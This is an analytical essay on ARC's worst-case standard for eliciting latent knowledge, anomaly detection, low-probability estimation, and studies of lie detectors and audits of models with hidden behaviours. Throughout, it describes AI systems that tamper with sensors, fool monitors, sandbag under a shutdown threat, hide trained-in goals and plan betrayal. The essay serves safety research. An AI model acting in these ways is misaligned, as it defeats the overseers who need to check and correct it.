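ARC has given reasons for the worst-case demand that do not depend on training a model on a detector's verdicts, and Christiano was applying the demand before the ELK report introduced the reporter. A developer who never trained a model this way would not face the evasion that Cundy and Gleave produced, but would still have ARC's other reasons to consider.

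### An older standard

In *My research methodology*, Christiano held every alignment method he had worked on to the same standard. The essay refers to "our 2021 models" and doesn't mention ELK. Its last example stops at a problem with searching for the concepts that would help people predict best, and the ELK report of December 2021 continues from there. On 27 April 2021, Christiano announced in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was now working full-time on ARC. *My research methodology* describes only "my research", so the standard may well be older than the organisation.

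Plain human feedback was the first method Christiano rejected. The set-up was essentially the SmartVault without a reporter, and it failed in the same way, because the search could pick a plan that made the cameras show something convincing but false. Christiano added details to see whether this failure story was coherent. An AI designing a computing cluster might choose configuration files with security holes nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The AI and the attacker might together corrupt the tests of the cluster's performance. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He could see no contradiction in it, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

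Next he considered giving the human raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. The trouble is that the AI found its model of the world by trying out a vast number of candidates, and nobody can break that work into pieces small enough for assistants. The resulting model predicts valuable "off-screen" facts that people can't get any other way, such as what code a computer is running. People who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors who do, but if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which the off-screen computers hack the cameras.

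Neither method includes a reporter, so ARC can't have derived its standard from the reporter's purpose. But in both stories the damage comes from an AI that searches for plans people will rate highly, and the same kind of search makes the SmartVault dangerous. The demand is older than the reporter, but that doesn't show that Christiano would have adopted it if AIs didn't search this way.

### Sudden failure and quick research

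Christiano and colleagues say they focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI will break down soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can replace it. Any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once AI overtakes people in important areas, possibly with no clear warning until the danger is close. Rapid AI progress would make this much worse. Their explanation doesn't mention what people will do with the reporter's answers.

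An inspector has the same problem. Suppose a regulator uses reporters, all trained by the same method, only to certify new models each year. For three years, the models represent the world roughly as people do, and the method produces direct translators. In the fourth year, a larger model uses concepts so different from ours that the method produces a human simulator. This reporter does as well as the earlier ones on every episode the regulator can label, so the regulator keeps issuing certificates. This happens even though nobody has searched for plans that fool the reporter or trained a model on its answers.

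The regulator, however, could manage with a weaker rule than ARC's. A method that sometimes failed would be tolerable if people could predict the failures, or if a wrong certificate did little harm. Fear of sudden failure also doesn't, on its face, justify giving an unlikely failure the same weight as a likely one.

The best argument for the worst-case demand is that nobody knows how likely a method is to fail. Any estimate that nine runs in ten produce a direct translator would have to come from today's models, and the worry is about models unlike today's. Someone who can't say how likely a failure is in future systems has some reason to reject a method as soon as the failure looks plausible. This seems a decent argument about a method that has to last through many generations of AI, but it is a weak one about a reporter that people will use once, on a model they already have and can test.

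ARC's other stated reason is speed. Christiano finds it easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, and he can use simple or extreme examples. Christiano and colleagues add that they can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and can study problems that don't yet arise in experiments because current models are too weak. If their game has a winning strategy, aiming for the harder goal also narrows the search for it.

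Theoretical computer scientists have long worked in a similar way. They judge an algorithm by the input it handles worst, such as the network on which a route-finder is slowest, even though nobody chooses networks to make it slow. Christiano also compares his method to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

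These are good reasons to do research this way, but they don't set a standard for using the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in a short statement of its methods that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". If every network that gradient descent produces stored the locations of objects in a form that a simple probe can read, the probe would be useful for inspecting real networks. ARC's breaker could still defeat it by describing a predictor that stores the locations differently.

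Christiano answers that a technique that fails on simple, made-up predictors is unlikely to work on complicated real ones. He expects powerful networks to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, among much else. He argues that a bigger and messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. The second effect matters much more if a reporter has to be right about everything the network knows than if an inspector has only a few questions.

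### A misleading reporter without any pressure

The human simulator is a more direct reason for the worst-case demand, because it comes from how people train the reporter and would mislead even an inspector who runs no search.

Suppose an inspector watches a recording and concludes that there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is safe. The inspector then asks a reporter, believing that it gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time whether the diamond is there or not, and it answers "yes". By Bayes' rule, the odds that the diamond is safe rise from 9 to 1 to

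9 × (0.95 / 0.05) = 171 to 1,

or about 99.4 per cent. But if the reporter is a human simulator, it said "yes" because the recording would convince a person, which the inspector already knew. The right figure is still 90 per cent. Among many such cases, one in ten diamonds would be missing, and the inspector would expect fewer than one in 170.

The ELK report describes many attempts to make training prefer the direct translator, and they fail for reasons unrelated to how people will use the answers. One attempt is to penalise complicated reporters, but the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the human simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of fields, a level below atoms, molecules and solid bodies. To count the people in a room, a translator would have to work up through all those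 levels.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But lookups may still be slow if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, and imitating a person may take little computation on the training episodes. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset on which the penalty would favor the translator, and they left this for further research.

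"Eliciting latent knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that read the later stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, whereas a human simulator has to wait for the predicted video. In response, the breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can settle either question will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

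In these rounds, the breaker changes how the predictor works and what the training data contain. No planner is looking for the reporter's mistakes, so an inspector who trained a reporter by any of these methods would run the same risk.

The inspector can't tell from any of this how large the risk is. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on anomaly detection, Christiano describes a toy version of the vault. A robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid monitored by two cameras and a pressure plate, and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. He expects that simply training a classifier would be enough to tell real safety from tampering there, because there is very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn. So this reason for the demand matters when a predictor's concepts are very different from ours, and nobody knows how different they will be.

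### ARC's later programmes

If ARC held its standard only because of how it planned to use a reporter, one might expect the standard to change whenever ARC's methods did. ARC has since worked on three further ideas, which involve training to different degrees.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea behind the experiments with Alice-like and Bob-like names, flags an output that a model has produced for an unusual reason. Suppose several cameras in a large set of trusted recordings always show the diamond from consistent angles. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's internals produce this pattern. When a new forecast also shows the diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped this test would also catch a model with the goal of making paperclips that predicts videos accurately in training only to survive. When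 such a model later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion, its answers depend on its strategy rather than, as in training, on its beliefs about the videos. A flag serves mainly as an alarm, but people can also use it to retrain the model or, in the toy vault, to reject a robot's plan. ARC was then working on the worst case, although Christiano also welcomed pragmatic methods that would work on large real networks even if they would not scale indefinitely.

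The Alignment Research Center's second idea is low probability estimation, which tries to measure failures too rare for testing to reveal. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on language models with one, two and four layers, in which one particular next word stood in for a catastrophe. The models would produce the chosen words between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

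The approach closest to ARC's hopes splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different runs. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 runs would give more than four billion. The approach did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. ARC still prefers its own direction because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the word, and some are too hard to find. A model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives one particular code is infeasible, but we can estimate its probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the codes as random.

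Here ARC intends to use the estimate in training, ideally by gradient descent on it directly. In a talk on the work, Hilton also proposed using the estimates to choose between models. The aim is still to control worst-case behaviour.

ARC's 2026 plan combines several of these ideas. According to Michael Winer of ARC, who speaks only for himself, researchers would first record each new piece of structure as it forms during a model's training. They would use these records to improve an estimator of catastrophic risk, then use the estimator's output in training. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which for ARC means that it must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

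Winer illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers. Score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Ordinary sampling gives an average of

(520 − 480) / 1,000 = 0.04,

on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts from a theory, here that both scores are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. Each checked number then counts only for itself, and the estimate is

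(520 − 480) / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000004.

The theory could be wrong, but ARC is betting that whenever such a theory fails, there is a better argument to add to the estimator. ARC's 2024 overview states the requirement in its strongest form: for these methods to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must have an explanation.

The plan to watch training also comes from worst-case reasoning. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except which inputs give which outputs. Winer says that if a network's weights were scrambled in this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless. That would rule out ordinary audits, in which an inspector receives a finished model, even though nobody would be training on the inspector's verdict. This is a possibility in principle, and Winer doesn't claim that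 ordinary training scrambles networks like this.

ARC has kept the worst-case aim through every change of method. It already had this aim in 2022, when the main output was an alarm, which is some evidence that ARC doesn't hold it only for the sake of training. The 2026 plan is not evidence either way, because it uses the estimate directly in training.

Winer gives one reason that would also apply to an inspector. He thinks people can safely learn about a model's inputs by sampling them, because natural inputs aren't designed to fool anyone. But gradient descent has "heavily optimized" the model's weights to look good to people and possibly to fool them. So by the time a model is inspected, it can have been through long selection for whatever impresses human raters, even if no reporter took part in its training.

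This reason applies more to chatbots and agents, which learn from human approval, than to the SmartVault's predictor, which learned only to match what the camera later showed. It is also a reason to fear human simulators in particular. Behaviour that training selected because it fooled the raters will also fool a simulation of the raters, so a human simulator is likely to fail just where the inspector needs help. The earlier training causes no special trouble for a direct translator, because it did not select for mistakes in translation. Winer's trust in the inputs is becoming harder to justify, though, because deployed models increasingly read text that other models wrote, and training has shaped those models too.

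### Doubts from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory team until early 2025 and then published a detailed critique of its plans. He thinks the full plan has close to zero chance of success, and he says ARC's researchers usually gave its ambitious version a 10 to 20 per cent chance. He says in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that nobody at ARC had a working algorithm for the general problem, or an idea of what one might look like.

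Matolcsi attributes much of the difficulty to harmless surprises. Suppose none of the trusted recordings involves nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to lift the diamond, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's so that the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show a safe diamond, and the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill would cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. Because ARC had committed to handling the worst case, everyone agreed that it needed a way to tell harmless novelty from tampering.

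Its proposal relied on half-finished tampering looking strange. If the AI has rigged two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI was honestly defending the vault, deleting half of its actions may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Researchers could therefore use the predictor to work out what would happen under many partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any version gave an incoherent picture.

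Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several gaps. A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion partial versions, although he expects an efficient search could handle that. The AI might hire people to do all the tampering, and then deleting the instruction to hire them leaves nothing half-finished. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest defence leaves half of the cameras exposed, so the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution for it.

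Matolcsi's objection to the alarm's other purpose, catching a model that turns on its users, doesn't depend on training either. A scheming model may always have done whatever would bring it power in the long run, so it could behave well in training and later betray its users for the same underlying reason. He couldn't see why there had to be a definition of "usual reason" that catches the betrayal without also flagging a great deal of innocent behaviour.

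An inspector could tolerate some of these problems. False alarms take time, but an inspector who checks a few dozen cases can handle a higher rate of them than a system that checks every action. Matolcsi himself expects work on anomaly detection to produce some useful techniques, even if it never solves the worst case.

In a companion post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi separates two uses for the estimates. People might want to know the actual risk, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a model turns dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability

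(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²,

but if they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The answer depends on what people write, and nobody can find it in the model's weights. ARC's position is that researchers need to know only as much about such correlations as the model does. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but he doubts that it leaves the estimates much practical use, because a model usually won't know how often something will set off its own odd behaviour.

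The alternative is to use the estimate in training, as a number to reduce. On Matolcsi's account, this is less demanding in one respect, because the estimate no longer has to match the real risk, and he thinks simpler versions of the idea could be quite useful. But the estimate has to be reliable enough that training doesn't just exploit its errors, and he regards a real bound on the risk as necessary for a worst-case solution.

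Matolcsi also repeats an example of Christiano's that would defeat the estimates in either use. A model behaves well until it sees the correct prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and then starts a coup. A test that filled in a factor at random would be right less than once in 10^307 attempts. Any estimate of the risk on such inputs would be so small that training against it would hardly affect the model, although the factors may one day become public. ARC accepts that it will need more sophisticated methods for cases like this. One could instead try to elicit the model's own estimate of when the factors will appear, but Matolcsi points out that this is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

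### Without a search for good pictures

One good reply to anyone who thinks these reasons are enough by themselves is that ARC has always had a use in training in mind. Elsewhere in their report, Christiano and colleagues do mention a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone using the reporter's answers. A technique that makes training prefer an honest reporter over a dishonest one with the same score might also make it prefer an honest AI over a deceptively aligned one. But their first reason for wanting a worst-case solution is that it could help people build a reward signal, and ARC's 2026 plan also ends in training.

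The other reply is that undetectable tampering may hardly ever happen unless someone is looking for a way to do it. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about subtle manipulation, such as the advert that turns a viewer into a paperclip enthusiast. They call it "rare by default" because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. The incoherent pictures in ARC's anomaly proposal suggest that the same is true of cameras. Suppose the diamond has gone and a random disturbance has a one in 100 chance of making any given camera show a convincing picture of it. If the vault has eight cameras and they fail independently, the chance that all eight pictures are convincing is one in 10^16. Otherwise, a careful viewer would notice that something is wrong, and a human simulator would report it. A single fault in a shared recorder is much more likely to freeze all eight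 pictures at once, but a moving clock in the room would expose it.

If nothing is selecting for good pictures, the two kinds of reporter will give the same answer to almost every question about tampering, and it matters little which one the owner has. This is probably the strongest argument for tying the demand to rewards and plan approval. Its weakness is that selection can come not only from the vault's planner but also from a skilled thief, a company that wants its model to pass inspection, or ordinary training on human ratings. An inspector who faces any of these needs a reporter that can withstand that particular pressure, whether or not anyone trains on its answers.

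Some facts are also hidden without any tampering. Suppose a model that forecasts the strain-gauge readings on a bridge has inferred a crack inside a girder, while the engineers who read the same gauges see nothing unusual. A human simulator would tell them that the girder is sound. This mistake needs no search and will happen about as often as bridges have cracks that only the model has detected. But the engineers don't need a method that works for every conceivable predictor. If a method usually gave them a direct translator, they would usually hear about the crack.

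## Auditing a model without training on the verdict

A reporter that is usually right is good enough for the engineers who ask it about cracks in their bridge. Someone who audits an AI without training on the verdict can often use a much less reliable one.

Suppose the AI that runs the SmartVault tampers with its sensors in 1 per cent of episodes, and the reporter catches half of the tampering. An inspector samples 1,000 episodes, about ten of which involve tampering. If the reporter's misses are independent of one another, the chance that it catches none is

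(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^1000 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 per cent. A reporter this poor would be useless for approving plans. It is good enough for the audit, and the inspector can compensate for a worse one by sampling more. If the reporter caught only a tenth of the tampering, about 4,600 episodes would still give a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one case. A search through more plans gives the reporter more chances to make a fatal mistake, while a larger audit gives it more chances to catch the AI.

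But if the reporter is a human simulator and people can't see any of the tampering, the inspector will catch none of it, however many episodes they sample. This combination is plausible because training on human ratings tends to leave only the tampering that people miss.

An inspector may not know which sort of reporter they have. Say the training method produces a human simulator one time in ten, and otherwise a reporter that catches half of even the invisible tampering. The chance that a tampering AI passes the audit is

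0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.007 ≈ 0.106.

More episodes bring the chance of clearing a bad AI closer to 10 per cent but never below it. An inspector who can accept that risk could use the method, given some reason to believe the one-in-ten figure.

False alarms can mislead an audit too. If the reporter wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest episodes, an honest AI will produce about 100 flags in 10,000 episodes, and the tampering AI about 149, of which 50 are real. Chance usually shifts such counts by only about ten either way, so the difference is clear. But if the reporter's false positive rate on this AI is actually 1.5 per cent, the AI would produce about 150 flags even if it were honest. The inspector has to know the false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, or check the flagged episodes one by one, which is easy if someone can open the vault and look at the diamond.

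### A weak hope and a strong hope

How accurate the detector must be depends on what the inspector wants to claim. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many. Moderate accuracy is enough, and the detector can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest, for example that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

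There is a case for pursuing each. People want to prevent harmful behaviour, and a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. But a model that carries out a sophisticated plan over many conversations without getting caught probably has to know what it is doing. Showing that it knows would also help inspectors judge whether a single dangerous action was a one-off mistake or something the model will do again.

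Both hopes are less demanding than ARC's goal. Even a 95 per cent claim allows one error in twenty, and it covers one model, while ARC wants a method that works on every model.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors. In the first tests, prompts encouraged models to either lie or be honest when answering trivia questions that they got right under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging given the worry that lies will get harder to detect as models improve.

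The second set of tests used lies that models had learned in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, each with a hidden behaviour that it would deny when asked. One version believed that its user was female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that it should use the feminine "allée" and "contente". When asked directly whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so.

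The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it lets through. Random guessing scores 0.5. The second score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Johnston and colleagues used for their anomaly detectors. Here it is the probability that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for raising a flag.

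| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained-in lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

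All the figures are medians. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 flags lies and honest answers equally often, so more sampling won't make it useful. One with 0.65 might catch 35 per cent of lies and flag 5 per cent of honest answers. In an audit of 1,000 answers with ten lies among them, it would flag about 53 answers, of which three or four would be lies. That could save an inspector a lot of reading, but they would still have to recognise the lies among the flagged answers.

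On trained-in lies, the Apollo probe was close to chance at the threshold Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary conversations. Its AUROC was 0.75, however, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four. An inspector could recover some of that information by moving the threshold, but would need labelled examples of the model's own lies to know where to move it.

The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the tested model's written reasoning, and rated its confidence that the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy on trained-in lies was 0.82, but the test favoured it. To make sure that a model really believed the opposite of what it said, Cooney and colleagues kept only the transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed this belief, so the judge could read something close to a written admission of every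 lie. They also never told the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning. The result is good evidence that a reader can catch a lying model that writes out its reasoning, but little evidence that it can catch one that doesn't.

Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method already detects. ARC's easy episodes have much the same limitation. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope is still plausible. They add that none of their models had been trained against the detectors, so even these results may overstate how well the detectors work.

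### Lies of a new kind

An inspector usually looks for something the developers have not already found, so a detector's score on new lies matters more than its score on familiar ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues measured both in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to make a model lie without special training. In one, a system prompt told a chess-playing model that exceeding a rating of 1,200 would mean permanent shutdown. The model then picked a bad move in a position where it had found the winning move under a different prompt.

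An answer given under pressure counted as a lie only if it contradicted what the same model had said when asked neutrally. GPT-5, a stronger model, then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of the labels.

Hopkins and colleagues next trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On kinds left out of training, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap.

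The transfer that did occur seems to have depended on surface resemblance. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters did well on the chess lies, which also involve pretending to be unable to do something. A detector trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their detectors learned what each setting looks like rather than what lying has in common across settings.

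They offer a possible explanation that would remain a problem even for an inspector with a much better detector. In some of their tests, a star next to a multiple-choice option led a model to pick that option, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. The part of the network that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that option. If so, the model wasn't hiding the reason, and training it to report the reason couldn't have worked.

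The best results came from asking a large model, without any further training, whether the AI in a transcript had lied. For Qwen3-235B, simple prompts like this gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Such a judge sees only the visible conversation, so it should do well when the evidence is there, but it can't help with the tenth theft, where the visible evidence shows a safe diamond. The experiment also leaves open how any of these detectors would do on a model that lies to protect a plan of its own, since the researchers set up every situation.

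### Measuring the reporter's error rate

The sampling calculation began with a reporter that catches half of all tampering. Someone would have to measure that rate, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can currently do so for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The measurement requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they think such examples are missing for three reasons.

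Much deceptive behaviour could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be reasoning about what its owner believes, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from rewards that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model started describing applicants from the other nationalities in more critical language. This fooled the monitor, but the model may not have planned to fool it. If a deception detector doesn't flag this case, the detector may have failed, or it may have correctly found no intent to deceive.

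Another problem is that a model may treat a test as role-play. One widely used test tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing itself snapping to attention before it assured the President that all was well. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The model may have been speaking false lines as an actor does, without lying to its audience.

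Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, but anyone comparing it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

Smith and colleagues also consider ways round these problems, including labelling lies from the model's written reasoning. This is sound for many current models, but it labels every lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning as honest. A detector that only noticed talk of deceiving would then score perfectly. They do not claim that detectors will fail on strategic deception, only that there is currently no way to find out, and that people will be reluctant to take costly steps, such as pausing a deployment, based on a detector nobody has validated.

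Questions about the SmartVault avoid some of this trouble. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so an inspector only needs to know whether the reporter's answer matches what the predictor has computed. But people can check this only on easy episodes, and a reporter that detects half of the visible tampering might detect half of the invisible tampering or none of it.

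Error rates are fragile even when people have labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that the original Apollo probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an apparent discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent. The drop hardly matters for the weak hope, because a detector that catches 73 per cent of lies is still excellent for sampling, but an argument that needed 95 per cent confidence in a model's beliefs could fail because of it.

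Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a capable model might interfere with the measurement by recognising a test of a lie detector, lying clumsily there, and saving its subtler lies for later. This could happen without any training on the verdict. The inspector would then measure a high accuracy when the real accuracy was low, and the misses would have a common cause.

### Hunting for a planted secret

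Researchers can also test a whole audit, rather than a single detector, by hiding something in a model and seeing whether others can find it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, tested the model's behaviour, examined its internals and analysed its training data.

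Several teams found the objective and the biases it exploited. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This is probably the best evidence that an audit can succeed without anything like ARC's reporter. It is more reassuring about developers' own audits than about audits by outside inspectors, who may never see the data. Someone had also deliberately put this objective into the data, whereas a goal that a model picked up by accident might leave no such clear evidence there.

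*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of game into a benchmark. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to some country or opposition to AI regulation, all trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful additional tool was a second AI that wrote many fragments of raw text for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read the model's internals, including Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, helped with some models but did less well overall.

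The misses were far from independent. In ordinary conversation the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts collected by Petri, another auditing program, it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs and the deference in 41. If the runs were independent, two ordinary runs would find the deference about 46 per cent of the time, and one run of each type about 74 per cent. In line with the weak hope, an inspector therefore gains more from a second tool with different blind spots than from using the first one again.

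How the researchers had trained a model mattered even more. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing it. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the tougher training, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which result to expect.

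Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour to find, so the benchmark couldn't penalise an auditor for suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys, and its auditors at first missed a bad model and accused the harmless ones.

### Retraining until the model passes

An audit stays an audit only if the verdict has no effect on the model, but it would be strange to leave a model alone after it fails. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists, as one benefit of detecting misalignment, that developers can look for ways to prevent it by iterating, or even training, against the detector. Training directly on the verdict brings back the evasion that Cundy and Gleave observed. Discarding the model, then training and auditing another, is different from training directly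 on the verdict.

Matt MacDermott compares the two in a 2025 forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose that only 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned AIs and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a slight change to a misaligned AI is enough to get it through. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, the misaligned AIs will probably just learn to pass, and the chance that the finished AI is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. If the developer instead tests only finished AIs, discards any that fail and tries another idea at random, the AI that eventually passes is aligned with probability

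(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

MacDermott concludes that using a misalignment detector in training is doomed, but that using one to accept or reject finished models is a good idea. He concedes that the second use helps little under more pessimistic assumptions. If only 1 per cent of alignment ideas work and aligned AIs are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, an accepted AI is aligned about 2 per cent of the time.

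Retraining this way does turn the verdict into a mild selection signal. It selects for AIs that don't tamper and for AIs whose tampering the reporter can't see. Suppose a developer trains ten AIs. One is honest, eight tamper visibly and one tampers invisibly. If the reporter is a human simulator, the honest AI and the invisible tamperer both pass, so a developer who deploys one of them at random has an even chance of choosing the honest one, up from one in ten. Auditing the same two AIs again won't improve those odds.

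The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which another forum member calls very unrealistic in a reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*. Successive attempts come from the same people with much the same ideas, so every failure is evidence that those ideas are bad. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 19 per cent of its attempts will produce an aligned AI, because the problem is easy, and that 1 per cent will, because it is hard. The average is still 10 per cent, and the test is as before. If the first AI passes, the probability that it is aligned is 50 per cent. If the first five fail and the sixth passes, the probability is about 38 per cent, and after ten failures it is about 25 per cent. An inspector should therefore ask how many models the developer discarded before submitting this one.

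A developer may also lack the time or money to keep retraining until an AI passes. At the pass rate in MacDermott's example, this takes between five and six training runs on average, and each run costs $10 billion in the reply's hypothetical. Someone who can afford only one run might do better by training on the test, if this raises the share of aligned AIs enough to make up for weakening the test. For example, if the share rose from 10 to 40 per cent while the test's power fell from 9:1 to 2:1, a passing AI would be aligned about 57 per cent of the time, up from 50. Whether training on a reporter's answers would ever have such an effect is an open question. The reply's other suggestion, using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, seems safer.

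Inspectors can also apply too much optimisation pressure. Redwood Research warns that enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. An inspector who generates a million strange episodes and reports the worst is also optimising, and is likely to find the reporter's false alarms.

### Time per question and missing knowledge

ARC requires that an honest system use few more resources than a dishonest one. This partly limits the computation spent running the reporter, and an audit can meet that limit more easily because it consults the reporter less often. If answering a question takes 100 times as much computation as forecasting what a plan will do, consulting the reporter on a billion plans would multiply the vault's computation by about 100. Consulting it on only 1,000 sampled episodes would add 0.01 per cent. An inspector can therefore use a direct translator that is far too slow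 for the vault's search, and can also have people spend days on a single flagged episode.

The condition also applies to training, where an audit gains much less. The breaker's objection that teaching people with AI assistants might cost far more than training the predictor still holds. Say the predictor cost $100 million and the teaching would cost $300 million. The inspector has to pay the full $300 million before anyone can label a single episode that involves the unfamiliar physics, whether they have one question or a billion. An inspector who can't afford this can't make up for the missing concepts with more computation.

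A law requiring every developer to pay for the audit would remove the competitive reason for keeping costs low, but would not change the total cost.

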